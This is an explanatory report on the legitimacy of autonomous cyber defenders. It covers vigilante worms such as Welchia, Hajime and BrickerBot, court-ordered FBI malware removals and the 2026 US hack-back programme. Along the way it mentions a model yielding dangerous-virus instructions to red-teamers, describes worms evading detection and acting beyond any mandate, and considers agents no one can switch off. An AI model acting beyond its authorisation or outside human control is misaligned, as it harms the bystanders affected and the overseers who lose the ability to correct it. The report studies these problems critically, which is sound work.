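# Autonomous AI agents that defend against other agents: can their power be legitimate?

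## What an autonomous defender is and what would make its power legitimate

An autonomous defender is software that detects a threat and acts against it without waiting for a person to approve each action. Banks and email providers already run modest versions, and newer ones are AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps and can operate other software. The history begins well before such agents, with worms (programs that copy themselves across a network) that spread in 2003 to repair the machines they reached, and extends to proposals for a single AI that would police all the others. One recurring worry is that outsiders usually can't tell a well-meaning defender from an ill-meaning one, a problem this report calls unverifiable intent. Another is that a defender may drift from stopping attacks to coercing people who attacked nobody.

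Suppose a freight broker rents a cloud server and runs an agent on it that books container slots. A port's booking page returns errors, and the agent retries it four hundred times in a minute. The port's defender classifies the retries as an attack. In less than a second, it cuts the connection, cancels the broker's account and, under an arrangement between the port and the cloud company, freezes the rented server with everything on it, including her bookings at six other ports. An hour later the broker calls the port and asks who allowed it.

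Her agent was a false positive, a harmless agent that a defender treats as a threat. But she did not ask whether the defender had made a mistake, and her question would keep its force if a thief really had taken over her agent. She asked about the defender's mandate: the permission it has, from whom, against whom and for which actions. Behind that lies a question about legitimacy, the moral standing to exercise power over others, as distinct from exercising it with good results. (Sociologists use the word differently, for the public's belief that a power is rightful. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses it that way, and observes that even a perfectly benevolent AI could meet a full-blown crisis of public acceptance.)

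### Refusing, protecting and enforcing

People who talk about "AI that fights back" often conflate three different acts. The first is refusing to help. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives the example of Anthropic's models, which block a user who wants to learn how to make sarin gas. The model withholds its help but does nothing to the user's machine. The second is protecting one's own system, as when an email provider's filter catches a phishing message or a DNA-synthesis laboratory halts an order that contains toxin genes. The third is enforcement, which means acting against another party's agent, machine or account to stop or punish what it does. The port protected itself when it cut the connection, and it engaged in enforcement when it froze the server. Cancelling the account falls somewhere between the two, because the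 port maintained the account but the broker's business depended on it.

Sorting these acts by who owns the machine is a good way to begin, but ownership does not measure how much power each act involves. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, counts even refusals as a way of governing users, because a company that automatically applies vague terms of service, with no recourse, takes options away from millions of people. He also describes car leases under which software disables the vehicle after a missed payment until payments resume. The driver cannot get to work, even though the lender may well own the car.

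Lazar measures power along three dimensions: its degree (how large and robust the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life they reach) and its concentration (how many people are subject to the same power holder). Cutting the connection scored low on all three, but freezing the server had wide scope because it affected bookings that had nothing to do with the port. Concentration is easier to overlook. If one vendor supplies the same defender to every port in the world, a change to a single threshold can shut the broker out of her trade, even though each port is only protecting itself.

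### The case for acting without a human

The argument for letting software act alone is mostly about time. Nouri first discusses two American policies that he considers too weak. Washington denies rivals the best chips, but Huawei links hundreds of lesser ones, and he reports that such a cluster ran a large DeepSeek model better than Nvidia's H800 chips did. AI companies build their models to refuse harmful requests, but Anthropic's Opus 4 still gave detailed instructions for acquiring dangerous viruses when testers played the attacker, and it carried out an intrusion across several computers without help. Open-source models of comparable power circulate with no one controlling who uses them.

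So he proposes a third pillar, "defensive AI". These models learn the patterns of normal activity and known attacks, then flag abnormal activity and contain it before any human knows something is wrong. He compares them to an immune system. Banks already flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and he would extend the method to electricity substations, DNA synthesis and detecting faked images during a crisis.

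The premise about speed is easy to accept, although Nouri gives no measurements of how fast attacks move. No person can review a card payment in a few milliseconds, and an attacker who automates an intrusion gains whatever time the defender spends waiting for approval. The security industry made the same demand more urgently after the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, an AI-model repository.

The premise supports a narrower claim than the slogan. Nearly all of Nouri's examples concern a bank, a utility or a laboratory that guards its own system, and an immune system likewise works inside one body, which it sometimes attacks. The comparison doesn't justify the port freezing a server that belongs to someone else. That requires a further premise, that the threat will otherwise return from the outside machine or spread to a third party. This is sometimes true, and then there is a serious case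 for acting on outside systems, but doing so also affects people who never agreed to the defender's rules. Nouri recommends research money, tested standards, help for small organisations, a seat for practitioners and protection of the defenders against tampering, but none of these gives the broker anyone to appeal to.

### Why good results answer only one question

Suppose the port's defender has stopped a hundred thefts, and the broker is its only false positive in a year. Does that record justify the port's power over her?

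Good results only partly justify power, according to Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University. He holds that when some people can shape the interests and options of others who cannot do the same in return, there is a standing objection to that power, whatever its purpose. It exposes those others to interference, places them below the powerful, and takes the shared terms of their lives out of their hands. Answering the objection requires asking what the power is for (substantive justification), how its holders exercise it (procedural legitimacy), and who they are (proper authority). A record of thefts prevented and errors avoided helps answer only the first question.

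Lazar illustrates the "who" with an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Phones could help trace contacts only through Bluetooth software that Apple and Google controlled, and the two companies chose a design that favoured privacy over integration with manual tracing. They may have weighed the two correctly, but Lazar objects that the decision belonged to public health authorities.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, sets out how power should be exercised when the stakes are high and the power amounts to governing. The powerful should use the least power that achieves the aim, follow clear rules that people know in advance, and treat like cases alike. Anyone facing an adverse decision should be able to see the evidence and mount a defence, and somebody must be able to remove officials who persistently break the rules. The port does poorly by these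 standards because it never told its customers what rate of requests counts as an attack, and it could have slowed the agent down instead of freezing a server.

The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that people who know better than others should therefore be in charge of them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) applies this objection to very capable AI. Some philosophers do think that whoever uses power wisely thereby gains the right to it, and their view is especially attractive in security, where hesitation can do so much harm. Lazar rejects this view, but he concedes that a good enough end can make an unauthorised act permissible all things considered, provided that no less objectionable means would do. Even then, he thinks, a moral residue remains. The concession seems right for emergencies. It does not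 extend well to a defender that runs all the time, because an emergency excuses an act, whereas the port has installed a permanent power to perform such acts.

Lazar also requires publicity, meaning that a reasonably competent member of the community must be able to find out whether those in power hold it legitimately. He imagines a town that picks a hundred special litter constables by secret computer draw and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders a resident to pick up litter that the resident did not drop. The stranger is a constable but cannot prove it. Lazar concludes that the town tried to confer authority and failed. Like the resident, the broker who sees "blocked by automated security" on her screen cannot tell whether the power used on her is legitimate.

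Explaining every block would be unworkable at machine speed, but Lazar allows that showing the decision system as a whole to be legitimate may also satisfy publicity. That helps defenders only so far, because *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) questions whether the most powerful AI systems are too inscrutable to meet even this basic requirement. Defenders also have a reason for secrecy that a benefits office lacks, since an attacker who reads the detection rules can evade them.

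If the port's defender stops a real thief, the thief may have no valid grievance. On Lazar's account, everyone else does, because unauthorised power wrongs the whole community, which has a right to decide who exercises that power. The defender would therefore owe bystanders a justification even if it never acted against an innocent party.

### The kindly master

The political philosopher Philip Pettit raises a harder version of the complaint, which applies even before the defender does anything. His *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* revives a Roman idea about a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he likes. The Romans still denied that the slave was free, because whatever he did, he did by permission. They called the relationship *dominatio*.

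Pettit's modern definition, in *Domination and Subordination* (2026), is that a person suffers domination in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will. The other agent interferes by removing an option, replacing it with a more burdensome one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. "Arbitrary" power in this sense means unchecked power, which need not be unwise or cruel. An employer who could fire a worker for speaking out dominates the worker even if, out of indulgence, the employer never does.

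Pettit contrasts this with Isaiah Berlin's picture of freedom as a set of open doors. He replies that the doors may all be open while a doorkeeper can shut any of them at his own discretion. This describes network defence almost literally. Every booking that the broker's agent made before that morning went through because the port's defender let it through. *Digital Domination* (2025) points out that a slave in this position will fit his conduct to the master's likely wishes, so the master controls him without intervening. Companies whose agents must pass a strict defender have a strong incentive to do the same, and to drop unusual but lawful behaviour that might trigger it.

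Restitution does not make this power legitimate either. In *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, an interview with Mounk, Pettit recalls that the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, its hated tax on the American colonies, but declared in an associated act that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists complained about the declaration. Similarly, a port that apologises to the broker and restores her server, but keeps its arrangement with the cloud company, can still do the same thing to her again.

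Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this argument to AI. Much work on advanced AI tries to ensure that it will care about human welfare. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they can contest it and can check it when they find its justification unconvincing. He is writing about superintelligence, but the point bears directly on unverifiable intent. On Pettit's view, even a proof that a defender means well would show only that it is a kindly master.

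Pettit requires a dominating agent to be aware of its power, so the broker's master is more plausibly the port's managers than a program. Lazar would look at control. If the people who deploy a system effectively control it, the power is theirs, but if it has learned its own behaviour and runs at a speed and scale beyond their control, perhaps the system itself holds power. This is awkward for the argument from speed, because the speed that makes a defender worth having also weakens its owners' control over it. Niko Kolodny, the critic Pettit answers in the 2026 paper, thinks that the central evil is being another's inferior, and that only natural persons can stand in that relation. On his view, the broker might be inferior to the port's managers but could not be inferior to their software.

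Lazar does not adopt Pettit's ideal. He argues that nobody can eliminate the mere possibility of wrongful interference, that trying would be undesirable, and that societies should reduce the risk of it instead. Pettit can partly reply that he asks only for enough security that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Trivial powers pass that test. A hobby website that blocks visitors on a whim dominates nobody in a way that matters, but a defender that controls people's access to their livelihood could.

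Pettit would keep the guardian in place. A state strong enough to protect its citizens from one another can also dominate them, so he would have the people control it through rules and checks that limit officials, courts and media in which anyone can challenge them, and a say in who holds office. He adds that someone who suffers from a decision should have reason to think it was tough luck, not the sign of a will hostile or indifferent to her. A false positive could pass this test. The broker might accept a frozen server if the system that froze it followed known rules and gave her a prompt hearing.

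### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, gives defenders a better hearing. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, takes the central problem to be how anyone could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that authority is justified when following it helps people act better on reasons they already have. Consent plays almost no part. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

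- The person would conform better to the reasons that already apply to her if she let the authority guide her (the normal justification thesis).
- The matter is one where conforming to those reasons counts for more than deciding for herself (the independence condition).
- The authority's commands rest on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to her (the dependence thesis).

Suppose a man's home router is infected with malware and, without his knowledge, is helping to flood a hospital's network. He already has strong reason to stop this. A defender that has traced the attack has information he lacks, so if it tells him to unplug the router, he will do better by obeying than by relying on his own judgement. Few people value choosing their own router settings for its own sake. Raz's conditions therefore seem to hold, though the man never voted for the defender or signed anything. If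 so, Lazar's requirement of authorisation from below is too strict, at least in such cases.

The port has a weaker case. Its defender weighed the port's interests but not the broker's, so it fails the dependence thesis however accurate its detection is. Another problem is that Raz's theory concerns commands, which give people reasons to act, and a defender that rewrites the router's settings commands nobody. One could argue that doing for the man what he ought to do anyway is a small wrong or none, but Raz's three conditions do not establish that.

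A deeper difficulty is that subjects may need to know who has legitimate authority. Raz wrote in 2006, in a passage Kirby quotes, that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects", since people who cannot form reliable beliefs about who has authority cannot reliably follow it. Kirby asks whether this is a fourth condition, and finds that Raz's views conflict on it. Raz needs the condition to explain how authority respects people's reliance on their own judgement, because it lets them judge for themselves whom to follow. But the condition would stop a government from directing citizens who do not believe in its authority, and Raz's political theory seems to require that a government may do this if it is right about the good life.

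Without the condition, a defender could hold rightful authority over millions of people who cannot tell it from malware. Keeping the condition means that a defender whose intent cannot be verified has no claim to authority, even on the theory most favourable to defenders, unless a public record of its past conduct can substitute for knowledge of its motives. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* reads Raz as accepting such a record, provided subjects can still evaluate it independently, which becomes doubtful when the authority is far more capable than they are. How much outsiders can verify is partly a technical matter. The condition itself seems worth keeping, if only because a criminal who had seized the router would send its owner the same reassuring message as a defender.

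Lazar, Pettit and Raz would disagree about the broker, but each would need the same facts from her to reach a judgment, and those facts matter in any real case. They would need to know who gave the defender its mandate, whether that party had standing to give it, and whose machines the defender acts on. They would also ask what limits it has and whether those limits still hold when it runs faster than its owners can follow. Because a frozen server can ruin a small firm in a day, they would need to know who hears appeals and how soon. Finally, they would ask who can switch the defender off. Sparrow calls citizens' capacity to overthrow a government the ultimate check on its power. For the port's defender, a duty engineer with the right password might be enough, but if a program copies itself between machines, there may be nobody who can stop it, including its author.

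## Worms that patched or disabled other people's machines

The first autonomous defenders to act on other people's machines were worms, and they did so without authorization. Welchia (2003) repaired office computers. Hajime (found in 2016) took over household devices and locked out rival malware, and BrickerBot (2017) destroyed such devices so that criminals could not use them. All three followed fairly simple rules and were not AI agents, but they acted on a great many machines.

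### Welchia

On August 11, 2003, a worm called Blaster began to spread through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had announced the flaw and offered a patch in July, but many owners had not installed it. Blaster slowed networks and made computers restart around the world. A week later, a second worm, usually called Welchia or Nachi, began to spread through the same flaw.

According to an analysis by F-Secure, an antivirus company, Welchia looked for Blaster on each machine, shut it down and deleted its file, then tried to download Microsoft's patch. The worm's author had included links for only four language versions of Windows, and the patching did not always work, so F-Secure advised owners to check that the patch was installed. Welchia was set to stop once the computer's clock reached 2004. The code also contained a message, never shown on screen, in which the author professed love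 for a wife and baby, said the worm would remove itself in 2004, and apologized to "zhongli".

Welchia did most of its damage by searching for more machines to repair. Each infected computer sent out a stream of probes to find others, and when hundreds of computers in one organisation did this at once, they filled the network. The worm disrupted Air Canada's reservation system, and passengers at Vancouver airport had to queue for manual check-in, as CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* reported. In Kentucky it interfered with the state computers that handled Medicaid, food stamps and child support. An official there said the worm did no real harm to a PC but could slow it until it might as well have been switched off. Two days after the worm appeared, ITWeb's *Symantec security response upgrades W32.Welchia.Worm to level four threat* (2003) reported that the antivirus company Symantec had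 raised its rating from two to four on a five-point scale. Welchia also infected cash machines at two financial institutions. Poulsen (2003), in *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs*, called this the first confirmed case of malicious code getting into cash machines.

Accounts differ on how badly the worm, which seems to have been meant to help, disrupted the Navy Marine Corps Intranet, the network for the Navy's shore bases. In Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003), an officer on the network's staff said the worm had acted as "an unintentional denial-of-service attack", meaning a flood of traffic that makes a system unusable. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) reported that many users lost e-mail and internet access but could still use the programs on their desktops. The Navy said in IT World Canada that the worm hit only the unclassified part of the network and that earlier reports of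 a full shutdown were wrong, but even on this account sailors lost access to their e-mail. In *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, a message to a security mailing list, Weaver (2003) called the episode the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms and repeated a press report that three quarters of the network had been unusable.

In September, CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* reported that a virus had crippled the database the State Department uses to check every visa applicant against a list of suspected terrorists and criminals. In IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus*, a spokeswoman denied this, saying that Welchia never infected the visa system. She said the department had found the worm elsewhere on its network and quarantined the database as a precaution, so from noon until nine in the evening consulates could not run the checks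 and issued no visas. If her account is right, the outage came from a sensible reaction to a worm whose intent the department could not verify. For that reason, a harmless worm can disrupt its hosts nearly as much as a hostile one.

Ken Dunham of iDefense, a security firm, pointed out in InternetNews' *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions* that Welchia also left a way into the machines it infected that a malicious attacker could use. He added that patches installed without the administrator's knowledge cause problems of their own, since they may break software that a business is running.

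The worm did remove itself after its expiry date. Van Dussen (2004), in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, a message to other network operators, estimated that people had cleaned only 20 to 30 percent of the infected machines in the five months since August. The worm apparently deleted itself from the rest when they restarted in the new year, and traffic went back to normal. This is one operator's estimate, but it can be used both against the worm and in its defense. The worm caused a disruption that administrators failed to end and that stopped only with the expiry date. But if owners were that slow to remove a worm that was disrupting their networks, its author had some reason to doubt that they would ever install a patch.

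### Hajime

By 2016 the neglected machines included cameras, video recorders and home routers, many of which still had their factory passwords. Malware called Mirai hijacked these devices and joined them into a botnet, a network that one controller can command. Its operators used the botnet to flood targets with traffic. The targets included Rutgers University, the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, and Dyn, a company whose directory service lets browsers find websites. The attack on Dyn in October 2016 made major sites unreachable for many people in North America and Europe.

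That same month, Edwards and Profetis (2016) of Rapidity Networks described another worm spreading among the same kinds of device. They named it Hajime, Japanese for "beginning", to go with Mirai, which means "future".

Hajime entered devices much as Mirai did. Symantec's *Hajime worm battles Mirai for control of the Internet of Things* (2017) reports that it then closed four of the device's ports (the numbered entrances through which a machine accepts connections), including some that Mirai was known to use. Hajime had code for spreading but none for attacking anyone. Roughly every ten minutes, it displayed a message on the device's text terminal, which few people who buy a camera ever open. In the message, the worm's author claimed to be "Just a white hat, securing some systems". A white hat is a hacker who works for other people's benefit.

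Estimates of Hajime's size vary widely. Rapidity first estimated 130,000 to 185,000 devices, a range that SecurityWeek's *White Hat Hacker Created Mysterious IoT Worm, Symantec Says* repeats. Six months later, Symantec wrote that modest estimates put it in the tens of thousands, while Kaspersky, a Russian security company, counted about 300,000 in the same month. Hajime is hard to count because its devices passed messages among themselves instead of reporting to central servers, as Mirai's did.

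Hajime is also hard to shut down, which made its author unusually powerful. To change what Hajime did, he gave the network a new module, which the machines passed to one another until all of them had it. He could also open a command line on any single device. He could have used the same network to distribute an attack program, and Symantec warned that the protected devices could become a massive botnet if his intentions changed. In Pettit's terms, this power is domination even if the author never uses it to attack.

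The author took one precaution, which was to sign his messages with a cryptographic key and have the worm ignore any that lacked the signature. This kept other criminals from giving it orders and let researchers be fairly sure that the white-hat message was genuine. But the signature only identified the sender, and didn't show what he would do later. His conduct didn't make his intentions clear either. After the first research report listed bugs in the worm and gave signatures for detecting it, he fixed every bug and changed the code so that the detection signatures stopped working. Both a conscientious maintainer and a criminal would have fixed the bugs, and both would have had reason to hide the worm from antivirus software that might delete it.

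Welchia and Hajime had opposite weaknesses. Welchia ran on fixed instructions, so its author could not turn it to a new purpose, but he also could not slow it down when it began to disrupt hospitals, airlines and others. Hajime's author could update his worm after release, which let him correct mistakes but also make it do anything else he liked. Designers of later defenders face the same choice, and it has no good answer unless someone other than the author also controls the updates.

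Hajime's protection was also temporary. The worm made its changes in working memory, so a restart erased them and the device came back with its factory password and open ports. Symantec described how a camera could be infected by Mirai one day, by Hajime after the next restart, and then by a third worm. A defender with this limitation has to keep returning to the devices, and so keep its hold over all of them, for as long as the danger lasts.

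### BrickerBot

A permanent fix would have required new built-in software for each model, which is difficult and sometimes impossible to install remotely. BrickerBot's creator took a different permanent measure by overwriting devices' storage with random data, and owners often had to reinstall the software or buy a replacement, according to BGD e-GOV CIRT's *BrickerBot Author Retires Claiming to Have Bricked over 10 Million IoTs*. ("Bricking" a device means making it unusable.) Radware, a security company, discovered the program in April 2017 and named it.

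BrickerBot's author called himself the Janit0r, or sometimes the Doctor. Nobody has publicly established who he was, or whether he was one person. In a message quoted in PYMNTS's *Hacker Is Able To Create Worm To Sniff Out, Infect IoT Devices*, he wrote that the Mirai attacks of 2016 had dismayed him and that he had expected them to force the industry to act. After several more months of record-breaking attacks, he concluded that conventional means were too slow. He told reporters that a car or power tool whose safety feature failed nine times out of ten would come off the market at once, a comparison that Gizmodo printed with approval. He described his project as chemotherapy, a harsh treatment for a patient with no better option. In Help Net Security's *BrickerBot bricked 2 million IoT devices, its author claims*, he said that the program first tried to secure each device without damaging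 it, and that destroying the device was "plan B".

In his farewell statement, *Internet Chemotherapy*, janit0r (2017) claimed to have disabled more than ten million devices in thirteen months, up from the two million he had claimed in April. F5, a network-security company, treats the ten million as a claim, which is hard to verify because a destroyed camera looks the same from outside as an unplugged one.

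Some of the events he describes did make the news at the time. He says he disabled a few hundred thousand modems belonging to two Indian providers, and that an operation in Latin America cut off a few million customers of Movilnet, a Venezuelan mobile operator. He also says he disabled over a million cameras and video recorders, after which their makers issued statements and many owners finally installed updates. He commented "Oops" on discovering that some of the hacked devices he had taken down earlier had login names suggesting airports and other important facilities.

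The campaign may have prevented some large attacks, perhaps many, but the published numbers can't separate its effect from other causes. *Internet Chemotherapy* cites reports by Akamai, a company that carries a large share of web traffic. Akamai saw very large flooding attacks fall by 89 percent between the first quarter of 2016 and the first quarter of 2017, and saw none in the second quarter of 2017. The timing fits his story, but he selected the figures himself, and attacks tend to fall after a record year anyway. Cloudflare, whose figures he also cites, thought that a change in its own policies might explain part of the decline it saw. The total number of attacks then rose by 8 percent in the third quarter of 2017, when he was at work in India and Latin America.

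### Did any of these defenders drift?

The three worms show the range of methods open to a vigilante, from repair to occupation to destruction. Although they appeared in that order, they don't show that defenders turn coercive, because they had different authors and nothing suggests that any of them was continuing another's project. Hajime and BrickerBot were also active at the same time, and Hajime still had no attack code when Symantec examined it in April 2017. Evidence that defenders turn coercive would have to come from observing one defender over time.

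*Internet Chemotherapy*, written by BrickerBot's author about his own campaign, shows both his methods and his aims drifting. He says he began in 2015 with a non-destructive clean-up of internet providers' networks, which left him in control of hundreds of thousands of routers. In late 2016 he decided on sabotage because, by his account, an especially dangerous flaw left him no choice. He then used the routers he had secured as a base for attacking other devices. His aims had widened too. He writes of internet providers "under conditioning from my botnet", and notes with satisfaction that Deutsche Telekom paid attention when he disrupted its customers' service. By this point he was using the loss of service to put pressure on the companies, although the customers had attacked nobody. He had an obvious motive to present the sabotage as a last resort, but no such motive to invent the part about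 conditioning.

The Welchia family is a less clear case. A new variant appeared in February 2004 that removed a worm called MyDoom and installed more patches. Virus Bulletin's *More core wars* (2004) predicted that it would win the same "misplaced accolades" as the original, which some people had called a good worm. On web servers set up for Japanese, the variant also replaced pages with a list of dates that ran from Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 to the atomic bombs and the end of the war. Seltzer's *Next-Generation Nachi Worm Offers Political Message* (2004) found it hard to tell what the worm author's attitude was. If the original author wrote the variant, then within six months that person had turned a repair tool into a way to put political messages on strangers' websites. But no one has shown this, and a copycat could have altered the code. Seltzer expected some people to spread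 the variant deliberately because it was a "good" worm. If a copycat wrote it, they would have been trusting someone who had done nothing to earn that trust.

### The vigilante's defence

The case for the people who wrote these worms starts with the failure of owners and manufacturers to secure the machines. Blaster spread through a flaw for which a patch already existed. BrickerBot's author said the cameras it destroyed in 2017 were still vulnerable months after their makers had published critical updates. This is unsurprising given the incentives. A camera that is helping to flood a university's network with traffic still films the driveway, so its owner notices nothing, and the manufacturer has already been paid. The harm falls on third parties, such as the students at Rutgers, who have no contract with either.

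Ordinary morality permits a stranger to step in at such a moment. If a parked car starts rolling towards a playground, a passer-by may smash its window to reach the handbrake, and the owner would be foolish to complain about the glass. Removing Blaster from a computer that is infecting others is quite similar. BrickerBot is less similar because many of the devices it destroyed were merely vulnerable. Its author resembles a man who slashes the tyres of every car of a model with weak handbrakes. Lazar's allowance for unauthorised acts in emergencies also requires that no less objectionable means would work. *Internet Chemotherapy* itself says that providers could have solved 99 percent of the problem cases with simple changes to their own networks. Its author replies that they would not make those changes, which may well have been true of the providers he watched.

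Critics object first that the owners never consented. This objection is weaker against Welchia, because most owners would probably have agreed to have Blaster removed if asked. But agreeing to a repair doesn't mean agreeing to a stranger's permanent back door, and hardly any owner would have agreed to let BrickerBot destroy a working camera. The car comparison fails here too. When a regulator takes a dangerous car off the road, the owner gets a notice and usually a free repair, which the manufacturer pays for. BrickerBot left owners to bear the loss from the manufacturer's mistake. BrickerBot's author also proposed that courts treat insecure devices like an unfenced swimming pool, whose owner may be liable when a trespassing child gets hurt. That is a reasonable basis for a lawsuit, but it doesn't give other people the right to destroy the devices.

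The people affected also had no way to appeal. The signed message on Hajime's devices included the line "Contact CLOSED". A Movilnet customer whose phone went dead would not have known that someone had caused it deliberately. BrickerBot's author complains that nearly all providers falsely blamed such outages on power surges or faulty updates, but he does not seem to have considered that his secrecy made this easy. He praises one exception, a small provider called Sierra Tel, which told its customers the truth and got bad press for it.

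The most damaging reply concerns side effects, because it holds even for someone who doesn't care about consent. A worm's author doesn't know what the infected machines are used for. Welchia's author presumably didn't intend to delay passengers in Vancouver, and a scan that finds a vulnerable camera doesn't show whether it is watching a driveway or a runway. After the Indian outage, BrickerBot's author feared that India would blame China, at a time of tension between the two, and he publicly claimed responsibility to prevent that. By his own account, his effort to fix modems had nearly caused an international incident. *White worms don't work* (Weaver and Ellis, 2006) argued against proposals to fight worms with worms a decade before Hajime, and the later cases give little reason to revise its verdict.

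BrickerBot's author partly agreed with critics who said he lacked a mandate. In *Internet Chemotherapy*, he hopes that governments will one day set up a counter-hacking force with a global mandate to disable the worst threats, though he says he is not holding his breath. A few paragraphs later, he writes that he is not there to play by anyone's contrived rules.

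## Clean-ups by court order and the US programme that lets firms hack criminals

When BrickerBot's author wished for an official counter-hacking force in 2017, the American government had already been shutting down malware on other people's computers, with a judge's permission, for six years. In August 2026 President Trump went further and ordered a programme under which private companies will break into foreign criminals' systems on the government's behalf. Unlike Welchia's author, the people who carry out these operations have a mandate and answer to somebody who can withdraw it. How much this helps depends on how precisely the mandate describes the operation and whether the owners of the affected machines ever find out.

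### Deleting malware with a judge's permission

Coreflood was a program that stole passwords and bank details, and it infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. In April 2011 the Justice Department sued its unnamed operators in a federal court in Connecticut, under statutes that let the government seek injunctions against fraud and illegal interception. The department seized five command servers and 29 domain names. The court issued a temporary restraining order that allowed a substitute server, run by a non-profit organisation, to replace the seized ones. When an infected computer in the United States contacted the substitute for instructions, it sent the malware a command to stop running.

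The order allowed very little else, and officials could not look at anything stored on the computers. The stop command did not delete Coreflood, so the malware started again whenever the computer restarted and had to be sent the command again. Internet providers passed notices to their customers, who could opt out and keep Coreflood running. The FBI asked owners for written consent to remove the program permanently, and deleted it from about 19,000 computers whose owners agreed.

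Ten years later the FBI no longer asked first. The change came through Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. A magistrate judge could normally authorise searches only within her own district, so one warrant could not cover a botnet spread across the country. Since December 2016, a judge can authorise remote searches outside her district if someone has used technology to conceal a computer's location, or if investigators are pursuing a hacking offence that has damaged computers in five or more districts. Officers must make reasonable efforts to get a copy of the warrant to each owner, which they may do electronically.

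The FBI used this power in April 2021. Earlier that year, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China had broken into servers running Exchange, Microsoft's email software, and left behind web shells, small scripts through which an intruder can control a server from a browser. Many owners removed them, but hundreds of servers still had them weeks after Microsoft published a patch. A federal court in Texas let the FBI send a command through each web shell to copy the script as evidence and then delete it from the server. The command identified the script by its exact location and affected nothing else. The FBI did not install Microsoft's patch, as Welchia would have tried to do, and it did not search for other malware. A server could therefore still have the original flaw and another intruder's malware after the operation. The FBI emailed owners from an official account where it could find an address,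 and otherwise asked their internet providers to notify them.

The PlugX operation followed the same pattern over a longer period. PlugX is spying malware that the Justice Department attributes to hackers sponsored by the Chinese government. French authorities and the security company Sekoia had found a way to send it a built-in command that made it delete itself. Starting in August 2024, a federal court in Pennsylvania issued nine warrants, under which the FBI removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The last warrant expired on January 3, 2025. The FBI tested the command beforehand and reported that it did not disturb the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents. Internet providers told the owners about the operation.

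Most owners would surely have agreed to these clean-ups. But critics of the 2016 change, including Senator Ron Wyden, objected that one warrant could now reach a huge number of computers belonging to victims of a crime, and that the victims would learn of the search only afterwards. Some never learn of it, because the rule requires only reasonable efforts to notify them. A letter saying that the FBI has already deleted Chinese malware from someone's computer also looks much like the scams that internet providers warn their customers about. The judge hears only the government's side, and by the time the notice arrives, the owners have little left to contest.

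The usual defence of late notice is that advance notice would also reach the intruders, who could then change their passwords or hide better. This is persuasive for the Exchange servers but weaker for PlugX, because the French authorities had announced their own clean-up before the first American warrant. Late notice is tolerable in both cases because the warrants permitted so little. A judge with no technical training can understand "delete this file and nothing else", and the FBI had to return to the court when a warrant ran out. The port in the first section, by contrast, held standing power over the freight broker.

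### When a company asks the court

Courts also give such permission to companies, with less tidy results. In June 2013 Microsoft brought a civil suit in North Carolina against the operators of Citadel, malware that stole banking passwords, and obtained an order to cut off more than 1,400 Citadel botnets. Roman Hüssy, a Swiss researcher who ran the malware-tracking site abuse.ch, estimated that about a quarter of the roughly 4,000 domains Microsoft seized already belonged to researchers, including more than 300 of his own. The researchers were using them as sinkholes, harmless servers that infected machines contact instead of the criminals' servers. Sinkholes make it possible to warn the machines' owners, and Microsoft's seizure interrupted those warnings.

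Hüssy also objected that Microsoft's servers sent new settings to infected computers without their owners' consent. Many of those computers were in countries where a court in North Carolina has no authority. The episode shows that a judge can approve a list of domains without hearing from anyone who would correct it. Microsoft drew up the list, the named defendants were criminals who were never going to come to court, and the researchers who could have corrected it were not parties to the case.

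Microsoft still uses this method. Masada's *Disrupting the Service Economy Behind Transnational Cybercrime Operations* describes an operation against three services that supplied criminals with false accounts, fake websites and templates for impersonating well-known organisations. Since January 2026 the services had enabled more than a billion malicious messages. Under an order from a federal court in Florida, Microsoft and a partner from the health sector seized the domains behind them, and Microsoft disabled more than 20,000 accounts and blocked over 100,000 domains. It used AI tools to connect accounts and websites that at first looked unrelated. The Citadel case suggests that if such software links an honest business to the fraud, the judge who reads the application is badly placed to notice.

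### What the memorandum of August 2026 allows

None of this lets the victim of an attack break into the attacker's machines. American law has long forbidden this practice, usually called "hacking back", and lawyers and politicians have argued over the ban for years. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes the companies' complaint that they own most of the world's online infrastructure and have to defend it, but may not fight back. In March 2026 the administration seemed content with the ban. Thomas Lind, then a senior adviser in the Office of the National Cyber Director, told a conference, "We're not interested in fighting pirates with pirates", according to Tom's Hardware's *White House authorizes private companies to launch 'hack-back' cyberattacks*.

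Five months later, on August 12, Trump signed the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), the memorandum that sets up the new programme. A company that hacks back on its own initiative still commits a federal crime, as Mondaq's *White House Authorizes Private Sector To Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* points out. But companies in the programme work as contractors for the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security, so their hacking is part of federal law enforcement, which the anti-hacking statute exempts.

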